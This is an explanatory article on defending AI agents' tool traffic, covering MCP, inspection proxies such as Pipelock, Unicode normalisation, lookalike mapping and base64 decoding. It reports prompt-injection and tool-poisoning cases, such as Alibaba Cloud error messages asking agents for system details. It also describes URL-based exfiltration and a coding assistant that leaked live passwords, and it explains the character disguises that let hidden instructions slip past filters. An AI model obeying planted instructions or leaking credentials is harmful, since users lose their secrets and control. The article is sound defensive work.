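# Normalising obfuscated text and redacting secrets in AI agents' tool traffic

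## What passes between an agent and its tools, and what can go wrong there?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web service. The model only produces text. A program around it turns some of that text into tool calls, runs them and returns the results to the model. The text that passes between an agent and its tools, called tool traffic, consists of descriptions of the tools, the arguments the agent sends to them and the results that come back.

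Text coming into the agent may contain instructions that a stranger planted for the model to follow. Text going out may contain secrets, which are values that grant access, such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys. Two defences act on the text in transit. Normalisation converts different forms of the same text, including encoded forms, to one standard form so that a filter can recognise it. Redaction replaces a secret in a message and lets the rest through.

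### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent program runs on the user's computer and has a built-in shell and a separate tool that fetches web pages. The computer's environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit when they start, include an API key for a paid service. The key is there for another job and is not needed for the summary.

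Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and it may run on the same computer as the AI application (the host) or on a remote one. The host opens one client connection to each server, according to the protocol's *Architecture overview*.

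Before the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of accepted arguments. The application gathers these from all its servers and shows them to the model. For the page-fetching tool, the description might state that it retrieves a page and takes one argument, a URL. The model then picks this tool and writes the argument, and the client sends both in a `tools/call` request. The server fetches the page and returns a result. The application adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text from which the model produces its next output.

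Most of the trouble starts at this last step. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) points out that many agents paste tool results into the next prompt. Any string in a result is then disclosed, and it can also influence later calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, advises clients to give the model the errors that tools report as well, so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

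### Instructions on the way in

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream, and no syntax separates them. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) observes that every channel that puts text into the context is therefore a channel for injection. In the example, the owner of the web page could add a paragraph addressed to AI agents. When the agent fetches the page, the paragraph enters the context, and the model may act on it. The attacker never communicates with the model directly, so *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) and others call this *indirect* prompt injection.

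Instructions aimed at an agent can come from a well-known vendor as well as from an obscure website. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error responses with instructions for the AI agent that ran it. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), one response was a 7,153-byte block of English text with a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task and operating instructions. The company described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The connection carried a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, so a check on the sender's identity would not have flagged the response.

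An attack can also begin earlier, in a tool's description. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a hostile server can put instructions in a description and influence the model as soon as the client connects. The agent never has to call the hostile tool, because the model can follow the instructions using other, trusted tools. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite success rates of up to 72.8% in a test of 20 agents.

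A tool's name alone can lead an agent to call it. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), agents built on three models called a planted tool 39% of the time on average when it had a plausible corporate name and no instructions in its description. Effective attack wording also differs between tool descriptions and tool results. When *MCPTox* (2025) moved attacks written for results into descriptions, their success rate dropped sharply. A filter tuned to one may therefore do badly on the other.

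### Secrets on the way out

Exfiltration means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it. An agent can do this with its ordinary tools. If the planted paragraph persuades the model to look up the API key and "verify" it with some website, the model can read the key from the environment through the shell and put it into the argument of its next call. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists other places an agent with a shell can search for secrets, including configuration files, login keys and workflow logs. It also notes that the agent can publish what it finds in a comment or an issue on a public code repository.

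The simplest way to leak data from an agent is through a URL. Requesting a page sends the site the full address, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. An attacker who gets the agent to append private data to an address can then read the data in the log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. The request may happen in the background, for instance when the application loads an image. Embrace The Red reported this leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, according to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In chat applications, the agent doesn't have to make the request itself. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes how services such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a link leaks the data attached to it as soon as the agent posts it.

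Some leaks involve no attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reported that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. A defence that only looks for hostile instructions would have missed this leak because there were none to find.

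### Where an inspection proxy can stand

An inspection proxy is a program between an agent and its tools that reads each message and can pass, change or block it. It has three natural places to sit.

The first position is inside the agent program, or in a hook that the program calls before and after each tool call. A check here has the most context. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-DPT* that the host has access to the tool schemas, the intended action and the state of the system, and can still stop a call before it takes effect. But the check works only while the agent program keeps calling it. Joshua Waldrep, a developer of agent-security software, objects in Help Net Security's *Pipelock* that an agent under an attacker's influence can skip the controls meant to monitor it. Skipping a check is easy if the model must choose to invoke it, but harder if the program applies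 it to every call, unless the agent can change the program or its settings.

An MCP gateway sits between the host and the MCP servers and gives the agent one endpoint for many servers. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven such products. A wrapper does a similar job for a single server. Trail of Bits built one that can check every message, including tool descriptions, before it enters the context, according to the company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). The wrapper cannot check whether a call fits what the user asked for, because MCP does not give it the conversation history. It also cannot check traffic outside MCP, such as a shell command's request to a website. *Mandato* (2026) closes part of this gap with servers that accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot reach those servers any other way. This does not restrict the agent's access to the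 rest of the internet.

The third position is the network exit, where traffic leaves the computer or the container (an isolated environment for a program). It covers every program that communicates through it, whether or not the program uses MCP. Encryption is the main obstacle. When a program opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, it gives the proxy the name of the destination host, but the proxy cannot read anything sent after that. To inspect the contents, the proxy has to present its own certificate, decrypt the traffic, scan it and encrypt it again for the real destination. The computer must trust that certificate, and the proxy then handles all this traffic in plain text.

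The other obstacle is that programs can ignore proxy settings and connect directly, unless the operating system or the network blocks every other route. Messages between a local MCP server and its host don't pass through a network exit at all, because they stay inside the computer.

For the running example, with the page-fetching tool as a local MCP server, the positions compare as follows.

| Event | Agent program | MCP gateway | Network exit |
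|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description arrives | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
| The agent gives the tool a URL that contains the key | Visible | Visible | Host name only, unless the proxy decrypts |
| The page comes back with a planted instruction | Visible | Visible | Visible only if the proxy decrypts |
| A shell command sends the key to a website | Command visible, but not all that the programs it starts may do | Not visible | Host name, or everything if the proxy decrypts; nothing if the program can bypass it |
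| The user states the original request | Visible | Not visible | Only inside calls to a remote model, if the proxy decrypts |

No column is complete, and some systems use several positions at once. For example, GitHub's agent workflows put a firewall, an MCP gateway and a proxy for model calls in separate containers. The firewall records destinations, the gateway records tool calls, and the proxy records data about each model request and response.

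### Pipelock as an example

Pipelock is Waldrep's open-source inspection proxy. It can wrap MCP servers, sit at the network exit and, for some coding tools, run as a hook. Its central idea is to separate the agent's secrets from network access. According to the project's documentation on Glama, the agent process has the secrets but no direct network access, while the proxy can reach the network but holds none of those secrets.

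If the planted paragraph leads the agent to request an address containing the API key, the request must still leave through Pipelock. Pipelock compares it with patterns for known kinds of secret and can block it or, in supported message formats, replace the key with a placeholder. It checks the request before looking up the host name, because the lookup itself sends a message outside and could carry the key. Pipelock also normalises each fetched page and scans it for injected instructions before the agent receives it.

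Pipelock's protection depends on how it is installed, because starting the proxy does not block the agent's other routes to the network. Help Net Security stresses that container or operating-system rules have to do that. Unless encrypted connections are intercepted, Pipelock can check little more than the destination. The agent also still holds the key, so Pipelock has to recognise the key in outgoing traffic to stop it leaking. GitHub avoids this problem for some credentials by keeping the token for the model service out of the agent's container and routing model calls through a proxy that holds it.

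### Why each direction needs both defences

Inbound text needs normalising because its author may have disguised it. A filter that searches for a suspicious phrase will miss it if some letters come from another alphabet, or if the whole sentence is in Base64, an encoding of data as letters, digits and a few signs. The model may still interpret the text correctly. Outbound text needs redacting because the message around a secret is often legitimate. If a bug report contains a token in one log line, the agent should still be able to file it with the token removed.

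Outbound text can also be obfuscated. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists Base64 in URLs and in DNS queries (the lookups that turn host names into addresses) among the ways to smuggle data out. A redactor that searches only for the plain form of a key will miss the encoded form, so it has to decode the text before searching it.

The text a tool returns to an agent can contain secrets. If the agent reads a configuration file, any key in the file enters the model's context. If the model runs on another company's servers, the next call sends the key there. The key may also appear in later tool arguments. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing planted URLs and credentials to widely used AI services. Outsiders opened the URLs and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed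 AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*). The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen prompts from three companies that host models. Redacting secrets from a tool's result before it reaches the model keeps them out of such prompts.

Neither defence helps against a hostile instruction written in plain, polite prose. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack written as an ordinary office email that worked in 50% of tests on ChatGPT in 2025, and argues that filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss such attacks. Because the text isn't disguised, the filter would have to judge whether the email is deceptive, often without the necessary context. This is a good reason to inspect outbound text even where the inbound filter is strong.

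### Recall and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. *Recall* is the share of hostile or secret items that it flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Making a filter stricter usually raises both, so it catches more hostile or secret items but also blocks more ordinary work.

Harmless messages far outnumber hostile ones in most tool traffic, so even a filter with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 messages are hostile, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 9 of them but also flag about 100 harmless messages, so about 11 in 12 alarms will be false.

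A filter's measured false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own injection filter, which can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false-positive rate was 11.70% if referrals counted as flags and 1.51% if only blocks did. The lower figure leaves out referrals, which made up 68.5% of all traffic. Putting the same test texts into fixed templates, with no change to the filter, raised detection from 86.0% to 98.0% and cut false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%.

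## How does a filter see through disguised characters?

### What a filter compares

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns every character a number called a code point, written in hexadecimal after "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061. The Cyrillic letter а looks the same in most fonts but is U+0430. The fullwidth ａ, U+FF41, is a wide form of the Latin letter that lines up with Chinese and Japanese characters.

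The simplest filter looks for a fixed run of code points. To match "pass the salt", a harmless stand-in for a hostile instruction, it searches for thirteen code points in a row, spaces included. If the first a is Cyrillic, the search fails at the second code point, although a reader would notice nothing. If the letters are fullwidth, it fails at the first. The search also fails if a zero-width space (U+200B), an invisible character that marks where a line may break, comes between "pa" and the s that should follow.

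Most filters use regular expressions, which are patterns that can allow for variation, such as any amount of whitespace between "pass" and "the". This still does not cover the zero-width space, because most pattern-matching engines do not count it as whitespace, according to a DEV Community post about the prompt scanner PromptSonar. The parser that supplies PromptSonar with text also sometimes returns the invisible character as an escape code, which is six ordinary characters standing for one, according to the same post. JSON, the format of MCP messages, allows the same codes, so a filter has to parse a message before searching its text.

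A model may still understand text despite these disguises. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* warns that models can read and act on characters that people cannot see. A filter therefore has to repair the text in several ways, each for a different disguise, before its patterns have a reasonable chance of matching.

### Removing invisible characters

Invisible characters have ordinary uses. The soft hyphen marks where a long word may break, and the zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, as a table in UnicodeFYI's *The Unicode Odyssey* shows. A filter can delete these characters from the text it searches. Deleting the zero-width space rejoins "pa" and "ss", so the pattern matches.

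Project Navi's *Pipeline Architecture*, which documents a text-cleaning library, counts 492 characters to delete. More than half are variation selectors, which choose between versions of a character, such as the plain and coloured forms of a heart. Others reverse the direction of the text on screen. Such lists can have gaps. Pipelock's *Changelog* (2026) records that the project added three blank characters from the Korean script to its list in April 2026, after work on a benchmark exposed weaknesses in its scanner.

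Deleting an invisible character fails when it stands in for a space. If a zero-width space separates "pass" from "the", deleting it leaves "passthe salt", which the pattern also misses. Replacing it with an ordinary space would fix this case but break the earlier one by producing "pa ss". No single rule handles both cases, so a thorough filter has to search two versions of the text, one with the invisible characters deleted and one with them replaced by spaces.

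The tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, are an invisible copy of ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and signs, so they can spell out an entire hidden sentence. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrated this with a file that contained the words "Language Log" in tag characters between square brackets. The browser showed empty brackets, but a script that printed code points listed twelve characters between them. Cisco credits the security researcher Riley Goodside with showing in January 2024 that such text could carry a prompt injection. According to Cisco, this works because the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes, separates the tag part from the letter, and the model then works with the letters.

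A filter can delete tag characters or translate them into ASCII. Translation only requires subtracting a fixed number from each character's code point, and it lets the filter search the hidden sentence like any other text. The only remaining legitimate use of tag characters is in certain flag emoji, such as those of England, Scotland and Wales. Cisco offers a detection rule that raises an alarm only above ten tag characters. The flag of England contains six, so one flag passes, but two in the same message would set off the alarm.

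### Merging variants with NFKC

Unicode often has several code points for what most readers would call the same letter. Normalization Form KC, or NFKC, merges many of them. It first breaks characters into simpler parts, replacing variants such as fullwidth letters with the plain form. It then recombines letters and accents wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair. Most programming languages provide a function for NFKC.

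NFKC converts "ｐａｓｓ ｔｈｅ ｓａｌｔ" to "pass the salt". It also converts mathematical italic letters to ordinary ones, a superscript ² to 2, and the single character ﬁ to f and i. The long s of old printed books becomes s, so "paſs the ſalt" also becomes "pass the salt".

NFKC does not change the Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats it as a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin a. The email-security company Mimecast warns developers about this and adds that zero-width joiners also remain. NFKC leaves tag characters unchanged too, so running it alone deals with only one family of disguises.

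### Mapping lookalikes

For letters that merely look alike, the Unicode Consortium publishes a separate data file of "confusables". The file assigns each character a prototype, which is one or more characters that stand for its shape. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as UTS 39, uses the file to turn a string into a "skeleton":

1. Split accented characters into letters and accents.
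2. Remove the characters that software normally ignores when it displays text.
3. Replace every remaining character with its prototype.
4. Split accented characters again, because step 3 may have produced new ones.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. For right-to-left text, the full procedure first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

Suppose the filter receives "pаss the sa1t", with a Cyrillic а and a digit one. The data map the Cyrillic а to a Latin a and the digit 1 to a lowercase l, so the skeleton is "pass the salt". The filter must convert its search phrases to skeletons too. For example, capital I also becomes l, so a search for "Ice" would have to look for "lce".

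A filter has to map characters by appearance rather than sound. Many older libraries convert Cyrillic to Latin by sound so that people can pronounce it, which turns the Cyrillic р into r. Someone who disguises "pass" uses р because it looks like a p, so these libraries would produce "rass". *Adversarial-Text Defense*, part of the documentation for the text-processing library translit, gives this as the main reason general-purpose transliteration tools fail as a defence.

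Implementations differ widely in coverage. The official file has about 6,565 entries, while Project Navi's library maps 66 characters, most of them Cyrillic and Greek. The shorter list misses more disguises, but it also changes less harmless text.

### Case, digits and spacing

Case folding makes "PASS THE SALT" and "pass the salt" the same. Unlike converting to lowercase, it also turns the German letter ß, which is already lowercase, into "ss", so "paß" becomes "pass". UnicodeFYI's *Normalization Attack* lists this among the traps for filters, along with the Turkish dotted capital İ, whose lowercase form depends on the language setting. Folding does little harm in pattern matching but suits trained classifiers less well, since translit reports that it reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points in models that distinguish capitals from lowercase letters.

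Leetspeak replaces letters with digits, so "pass the salt" becomes "p4ss th3 s4lt". A filter reverses this with a table that maps 4 to a and 3 to e. Some digits are ambiguous because, for example, 1 can stand for l or i. Genuine numbers cause more trouble, because the table turns them into letters too. If it also maps 5 to s, 1 to l and 7 to t, the order number 5417 becomes "salt".

Spacing can hide a phrase too, as in "p a s s t h e s a l t". The usual remedy is a pattern that allows any number of spaces, or none, between letters. Because such a pattern can't rely on spaces to show where a word begins, it also matches "pass the salt" in "the roads encompass the salt flats".

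| Disguise | What arrives | Does NFKC repair it? | Operation that does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullwidth letters | ｐａｓｓ ｔｈｅ ｓａｌｔ | Yes | NFKC |
| Long s | paſs the ſalt | Yes | NFKC |
| Cyrillic а | pаss the salt | No | Lookalike mapping |
| Zero-width space inside a word | Looks normal | No | Deleting invisible characters |
| Zero-width space between words | passthe salt, to the eye | No | Replacing it with a space, or optional spaces |
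| Tag characters | Nothing visible | No | Translating them to search them, deleting them to disarm them |
| Capitals | PASS THE SALT | No | Case folding |
| Digits for letters | p4ss th3 s4lt | No | Digit table |
| Spaced-out letters | p a s s t h e s a l t | No | Optional spaces |

### Why the order matters

The filter must make all of these repairs before it searches the text. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has listed the mistake of checking first since 2006, as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize" (canonicalising means normalising). In the entry's example, a program accepts a file path because it begins with a permitted folder. The program then resolves the two dots in the path, which mean "one level up", and the path now leads out of that folder. A closely related entry, CWE-181, covers programs that check text before they filter it.

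When a web request passes through several servers, each may interpret the same characters differently. *Lost In Translation* (Barnett and Barnett, 2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, compared this to a game of telephone. The same problem arises in an agent, where the model reads the text after the filter and may recover a phrase that the filter missed.

The repairs also interfere with each other. The confusables file maps the long s (ſ) to f, which it resembles, but NFKC maps it to s, the letter it represents. If a filter maps lookalikes first, "paſs the ſalt" becomes "pafs the falt" and the filter misses the phrase. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found 31 such conflicts: the long s, sixteen forms of capital I, seven forms of zero and seven of one. Running NFKC first avoids these conflicts because it replaces all 31 characters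 before the lookalike step.

Some systems still skip NFKC. According to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*, the domain-checking tool dnstwist applies its lookalikes to raw characters. That makes sense for a tool that generates deceptive names, but a phrase filter that copied the design would inherit the conflicts.

Sometimes NFKC has to run twice. Project Navi gives the example of a Greek capital Υ followed by a separate tilde. The lookalike step replaces the Greek letter with a Latin Y, which can then merge with the tilde into a single character. The library therefore repeats NFKC whenever it has replaced a lookalike, so that cleaning the text a second time should change nothing.

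Developers disagree about whether to delete invisible characters before or after NFKC. Project Navi deletes them first. In translit's *Normalize-First Canonicalization*, NFKC runs first, whatever order a programmer lists the steps in. Project Navi counts the thin space among its near-invisible characters and deletes it, whereas NFKC would have converted it to an ordinary space, so "Pass the salt" written with thin spaces becomes "passthesalt". This does little harm in a username, but a filter for phrases works better if it converts unusual spaces before it deletes anything. If NFKC runs first, an invisible character between a letter and its accent keeps the two from merging, and deleting that character later leaves them side by side but still separate. Running NFKC again at the end merges them.

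A filter may need to delete tag characters more than once. The AWS post analyses a widely shared Java function that removes them in one pass. Java stores each tag character as a pair of halves. If stray halves surround a complete pair, deleting the pair joins them into a new tag character, which the function has already passed. AWS's corrected version repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. The loop always ends because every round that changes the text makes it shorter. Python stores whole code points and does not have this problem, but the AWS code removes stray halves there too, because many models can put them back together.

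MITRE advises never decoding the same input twice, because a second decoding after the check can reveal something the check did not cover. Repeating every step before the check avoids this danger, but it can still create text that no later program would produce. In a copy made for inspection, the worst result is a false alarm, but in text that goes on to the agent it can change the meaning.

### Pipelock's six passes

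Pipelock, the inspection proxy introduced earlier, combines most of these operations. Pipelock's *Configuration Reference* names six passes for the text that comes back to an agent:

1. Zero-width stripping deletes invisible characters, so that a split "pass" becomes whole.
2. Word boundary reconstruction deals with words that have run together. It presumably puts a space where an invisible character stood.
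3. Leetspeak folding turns "p4ss" into "pass".
4. Optional-whitespace matching finds the phrase with missing or extra spaces.
5. Vowel folding presumably treats all vowels as the same letter, which would catch a misspelling such as "poss the selt".
6. Encoding detection looks for text in base64 or hexadecimal and decodes it, a subject with problems of its own.

The documentation for version 3.7.0 on Glama also mentions lookalike letters among the things the six passes handle, though no pass in the reference is named after them. The changelog calls the sixth a "scanner pass", which suggests that Pipelock tries its patterns again after each conversion instead of searching only one heavily altered text. Such a design avoids having to choose between deleting and replacing invisible characters, because it searches both versions.

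Some passes produce more reliable matches than others. A match after the first pass means that the text contained the exact phrase once the invisible characters were removed. After vowels are folded, a different phrase such as "pass the silt" can also match. An operator judging an alarm would therefore want to know which pass produced it.

Pipelock 2.2.0, from April 2026, added variation selectors, tag characters, direction controls and 18 unusual kinds of space to the characters its first pass deletes before the search for secrets. Deleting spaces is right here because an API key contains none. In a search for phrases, it would join words together, and the later passes would have to separate them again.

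After a match, Pipelock can block the whole response, strip out the matching text, log a warning, or ask a person, who has 30 seconds to answer by default. According to the reference, it logs a warning by default, which gives the operator a record of the disguised instruction but still lets the text reach the agent.

### Inspecting a copy or rewriting the text

A filter can normalise a copy, search it and then forward the original. Or it can forward the normalised text itself.

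Inspecting a copy leaves harmless messages unchanged, so the filter can use crude operations such as folding vowels. However, the model still receives the original, with every disguise intact, if the filter finds nothing. This is particularly dangerous with tag characters. If the filter deletes them from its copy before searching, it also deletes any sentence they hide, and may then forward the original email with that sentence still in it. A filter that works on a copy must therefore translate tag characters or treat their presence as a finding.

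Removing only the offending words is also harder when the filter searches a normalised copy. The copy may differ in length from the original, so the filter has to trace every character back to its position in the original text.

Rewriting ensures that the model receives what the filter checked, but it can damage harmless text, sometimes changing its meaning. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting. UTS 39 gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with this character and "names of" without it. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner, and its first syllable takes an unacceptable form without it. Removing joiners also splits a family emoji into separate people, and removing tag characters turns the flag of England into a plain black flag.

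NFKC and lookalike mapping also lose information. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105. Project Navi's table converts four of the six letters in "Москва", the Russian name of Moscow, leaving a mixture of two alphabets that a search for the Russian word would miss. To avoid this, translit lets the programmer choose Cyrillic as the target, so lookalikes in a Russian text become Cyrillic letters. The Unicode Consortium does not intend skeletons for display. It likens them to hash codes, which programs compute only for comparison, and warns that they can change between Unicode versions.

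Source code is a bad candidate for rewriting because programs depend on exact characters. For example, a test for a text library may contain fullwidth letters on purpose. Rewriting also causes problems for coding agents that edit a file by quoting the passage they want to replace. An agent that has received a normalised version will quote text that isn't in the file, and the edit will fail.

A filter can limit the damage by checking the context of each character. For identifiers such as usernames, UTS 39 permits joining characters only where a script needs them, for example between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. A filter for tool traffic could use the same rule to remove a joiner from the middle of the English word "pass", where it doesn't affect the spelling, and keep the one in the Persian word. Emoji would need their own rule, and the filter could keep tag characters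 only where they complete a known flag.

The harm from rewriting varies greatly between operations. Deleting tag characters breaks a few flag emoji, which AWS considers a minor loss for most businesses, but mapping lookalike characters or digits can ruin ordinary text. It therefore makes sense to remove tag characters and misplaced joiners from what the model receives, and to apply the cruder conversions only to a copy of the text. Where even small changes are unacceptable, as in source code, the filter can block or flag suspicious text instead of cleaning it. AWS suggests its filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, as an alternative to its cleaning code. The service blocks or reports messages that contain tag characters but never passes on a corrected version.

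### Comparing the two versions

Another proposal is to inspect both the raw and the normalised text and log where they differ. Searching the normalised text can reveal a disguised phrase, while the raw text keeps signs of the disguise that normalisation removes, such as a word that mixes two alphabets or an English sentence that contains forty tag characters.

Existing tools already do parts of this. PromptShield's *Unicode Normalization Detector* flags text for human review if NFKC changes it. Project Navi's library records how many characters each deletion or replacement step affected and logs a warning. Pipelock marks text as suspicious if a letter carries three or more stacked accents. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends that a system treat transformed text as untrusted until it has classified that text again. Classifying the raw message as safe does not show that the normalised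 text is safe.

A change under NFKC is weak evidence of disguise by itself, because scientific articles are full of superscripts and Japanese pages often contain fullwidth letters. If every such change raised an alarm, operators would soon ignore the alarms. Mixed scripts within a word are stronger evidence, and UTS 39 defines a test for them. Each character has a set of scripts in which it occurs, and the test looks for scripts that all characters of a string share. The characters of "pаss" with a Cyrillic а share none, so the string is mixed. A filter should apply the test to single words, because a Russian page that quotes an English sentence is mixed as a whole but normal. All four letters of "pass" have Cyrillic lookalikes, and the test misses a version made entirely of these because it uses only one script.

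The most useful log entry records a phrase that matches only after the filter has changed the text. If "pass the salt" appears only once the filter has translated tag characters, somebody almost certainly hid it there, whereas a page that shows the phrase openly may just be about table manners.

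## How does a filter find and decode encoded text?

### Four encodings of one phrase

Repairing single characters does not help if the whole phrase is encoded. An encoding rewrites text by a fixed public rule, so anyone who knows the rule can reverse it without a key. A language model may be able to read the encoded text directly, and an agent with a shell can decode it with one command.

Four encodings are common in tool traffic. All of them represent text that computers store as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Each character of "pass the salt" takes one byte.

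Hexadecimal writes every byte as two digits, using 0 to 9 and a to f. The letter p is byte 112, which becomes 70. URL encoding puts a percent sign in front of the same two digits. It is meant for characters that a web address cannot contain, such as spaces, but it works for any character. HTML entities, which web pages use for signs such as < and &, consist of an ampersand, a name or number, and a semicolon. Base64 takes bytes in sets of three, divides each set's 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters: the letters, the digits, + and /. If the last set has fewer than three bytes, equals signs fill the gap.

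| Encoding | "pass the salt" |
|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | `70617373207468652073616c74` |
| URL encoding | `pass%20the%20salt` |
| HTML entities, with one letter encoded | `pass the s&#97;lt` |
| Base64 | `cGFzcyB0aGUgc2FsdA==` |

### Why searching for the encoded phrase is unreliable

A filter could encode each phrase on its list and search for the encoded versions. This works fairly well for hexadecimal, where p always becomes 70. In URL encoding, the sender can encode any letter or leave it plain, so the eleven letters of "pass the salt" can be written in 2,048 ways.

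In base64, the result depends on how many bytes come before the phrase.

| Text | Bytes before the phrase | Remainder after dividing by 3 | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass the salt | 0 | 0 | `cGFzcyB0aGUgc2FsdA==` |
| I pass the salt | 2 | 2 | `SSBwYXNzIHRoZSBzYWx0` |
| To pass the salt | 3 | 0 | `VG8gcGFzcyB0aGUgc2FsdA==` |
| Now pass the salt | 4 | 1 | `Tm93IHBhc3MgdGhlIHNhbHQ=` |

The encoded phrase from the first row appears again after "To", but not after "I" or "Now". Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, and the phrase can begin at the first, second or third byte of a group, so it has three encoded forms. The characters at the edges of each form can change with the neighbouring text, so a search has to leave them out.

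YARA, a pattern-matching tool popular with malware analysts, can search for all three forms at once. The example in VirusTotal's *Text patterns* is "This program cannot", part of a fixed message found in most Windows programs. Hostile instructions are harder to match because an attacker can vary how they are written. Changing "pass the salt" to "Pass the salt" changes the base64, and according to a course page from Portland State University, YARA cannot combine its base64 search with the option to ignore case. Optional spaces and lookalike letters cause the same difficulty. It is much easier to decode the text first and then apply the ordinary patterns.

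### Decoding in a loop

Gitleaks, a tool that searches code and other files for secrets, includes a decoder that works roughly as follows:

1. Find runs of characters that could be encoded text. A base64 run must have at least 16 characters and a hexadecimal run at least 32.
2. Discard base64 candidates that contain only letters, because most of them are long names in program code.
3. Decode the rest. For base64, the tool tries the standard alphabet and then a variant for web addresses, which uses - and _ instead of + and /.
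4. Keep the result only if it consists of printable ASCII characters.
5. Put the decoded text in the place of the encoded text and search again.
6. Repeat until there is nothing new to decode or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Suppose a page contains `cGFzcyUyMHRoZSUyMHNhbHQ=`. The first round decodes the base64 and produces `pass%20the%20salt`. The second turns each `%20` into a space and produces "pass the salt", which the filter's pattern matches. A third round finds nothing left to decode, so the loop ends. With a limit of one round, the filter would have missed the phrase. The default limit in Gitleaks is zero, so it decodes nothing unless the user raises the limit.

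The readability check in step 4 is necessary because a lot of ordinary text is valid base64. The word "passport", for example, decodes to six bytes that are not text in any common encoding. One of the tool's tests, in the copy that Debian distributes, checks that the decoder leaves a string of 40 hexadecimal digits unchanged. Software projects often use such strings to identify versions of the code.

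The check is more reliable for longer strings. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII, so the chance that twelve random bytes (16 characters of base64) are all printable is about 1 in 150,000. For eight characters, which encode six bytes, the chance is about 1 in 380, and a filter that reads thousands of messages would often decode nonsense.

The minimum lengths in Gitleaks suit secrets. According to the source code of keyhog-scanner, another secret detector, a 16-byte secret takes up about 24 characters of base64, so much shorter runs are too small to contain one. A filter for phrases may need lower limits. "Pass the salt" is 20 characters long in base64, enough for Gitleaks to decode it, but its 26 hexadecimal digits are below the minimum for hexadecimal.

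The second step has a drawback too, because it misses some base64 data. A comment in the Gitleaks code gives an estimate of about 1%. For random data of the minimum length, the figure would be nearer 4%, since a short string is more likely to contain no digit or sign. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a quick scan, but a filter facing an attacker should probably try to decode these strings too.

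A phrase filter should also relax the ASCII requirement. Taken literally, the requirement rejects any decoded sentence in Russian, and any English sentence with even one Cyrillic letter or zero-width space. Accepting all valid Unicode text would solve this, provided the filter then repairs the characters in the decoded text too.

Decoding therefore has to alternate with the character repairs. The filter should delete invisible characters before decoding, because a zero-width space inside a base64 string splits it into two shorter runs. It should also apply NFKC before decoding, to restore fullwidth letters and digits to their ordinary forms. Case folding has to wait until after decoding, because base64 is case-sensitive and folding `cGFz` to `cgfz` changes what it decodes to. Mapping digits to letters can also change the decoded result, so it has to wait too.

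### Replacing the encoded text or adding to it

Gitleaks replaces encoded text with the decoded text, which keeps the surrounding context. In another of its tests, a hexadecimal value follows `secret=`, and a rule that looks for this word followed by a password can match only if both are in the same text. Replacement also lets a phrase filter find an instruction that is half plain and half encoded.

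pleno-dlp, a scanner for secrets, instead searches the decoded versions alongside the original. Nothing that was visible in the original can then disappear through a wrong guess about the encoding. A filter can have both advantages if it searches the text before decoding and again after every round.

In either case, the filter should decode only a copy, because an image in a tool result has to stay in base64 for the receiving program to display it. The decoder in Gitleaks records where each decoded piece came from, even after several rounds of decoding, so a filter built this way can find the matching part of the original.

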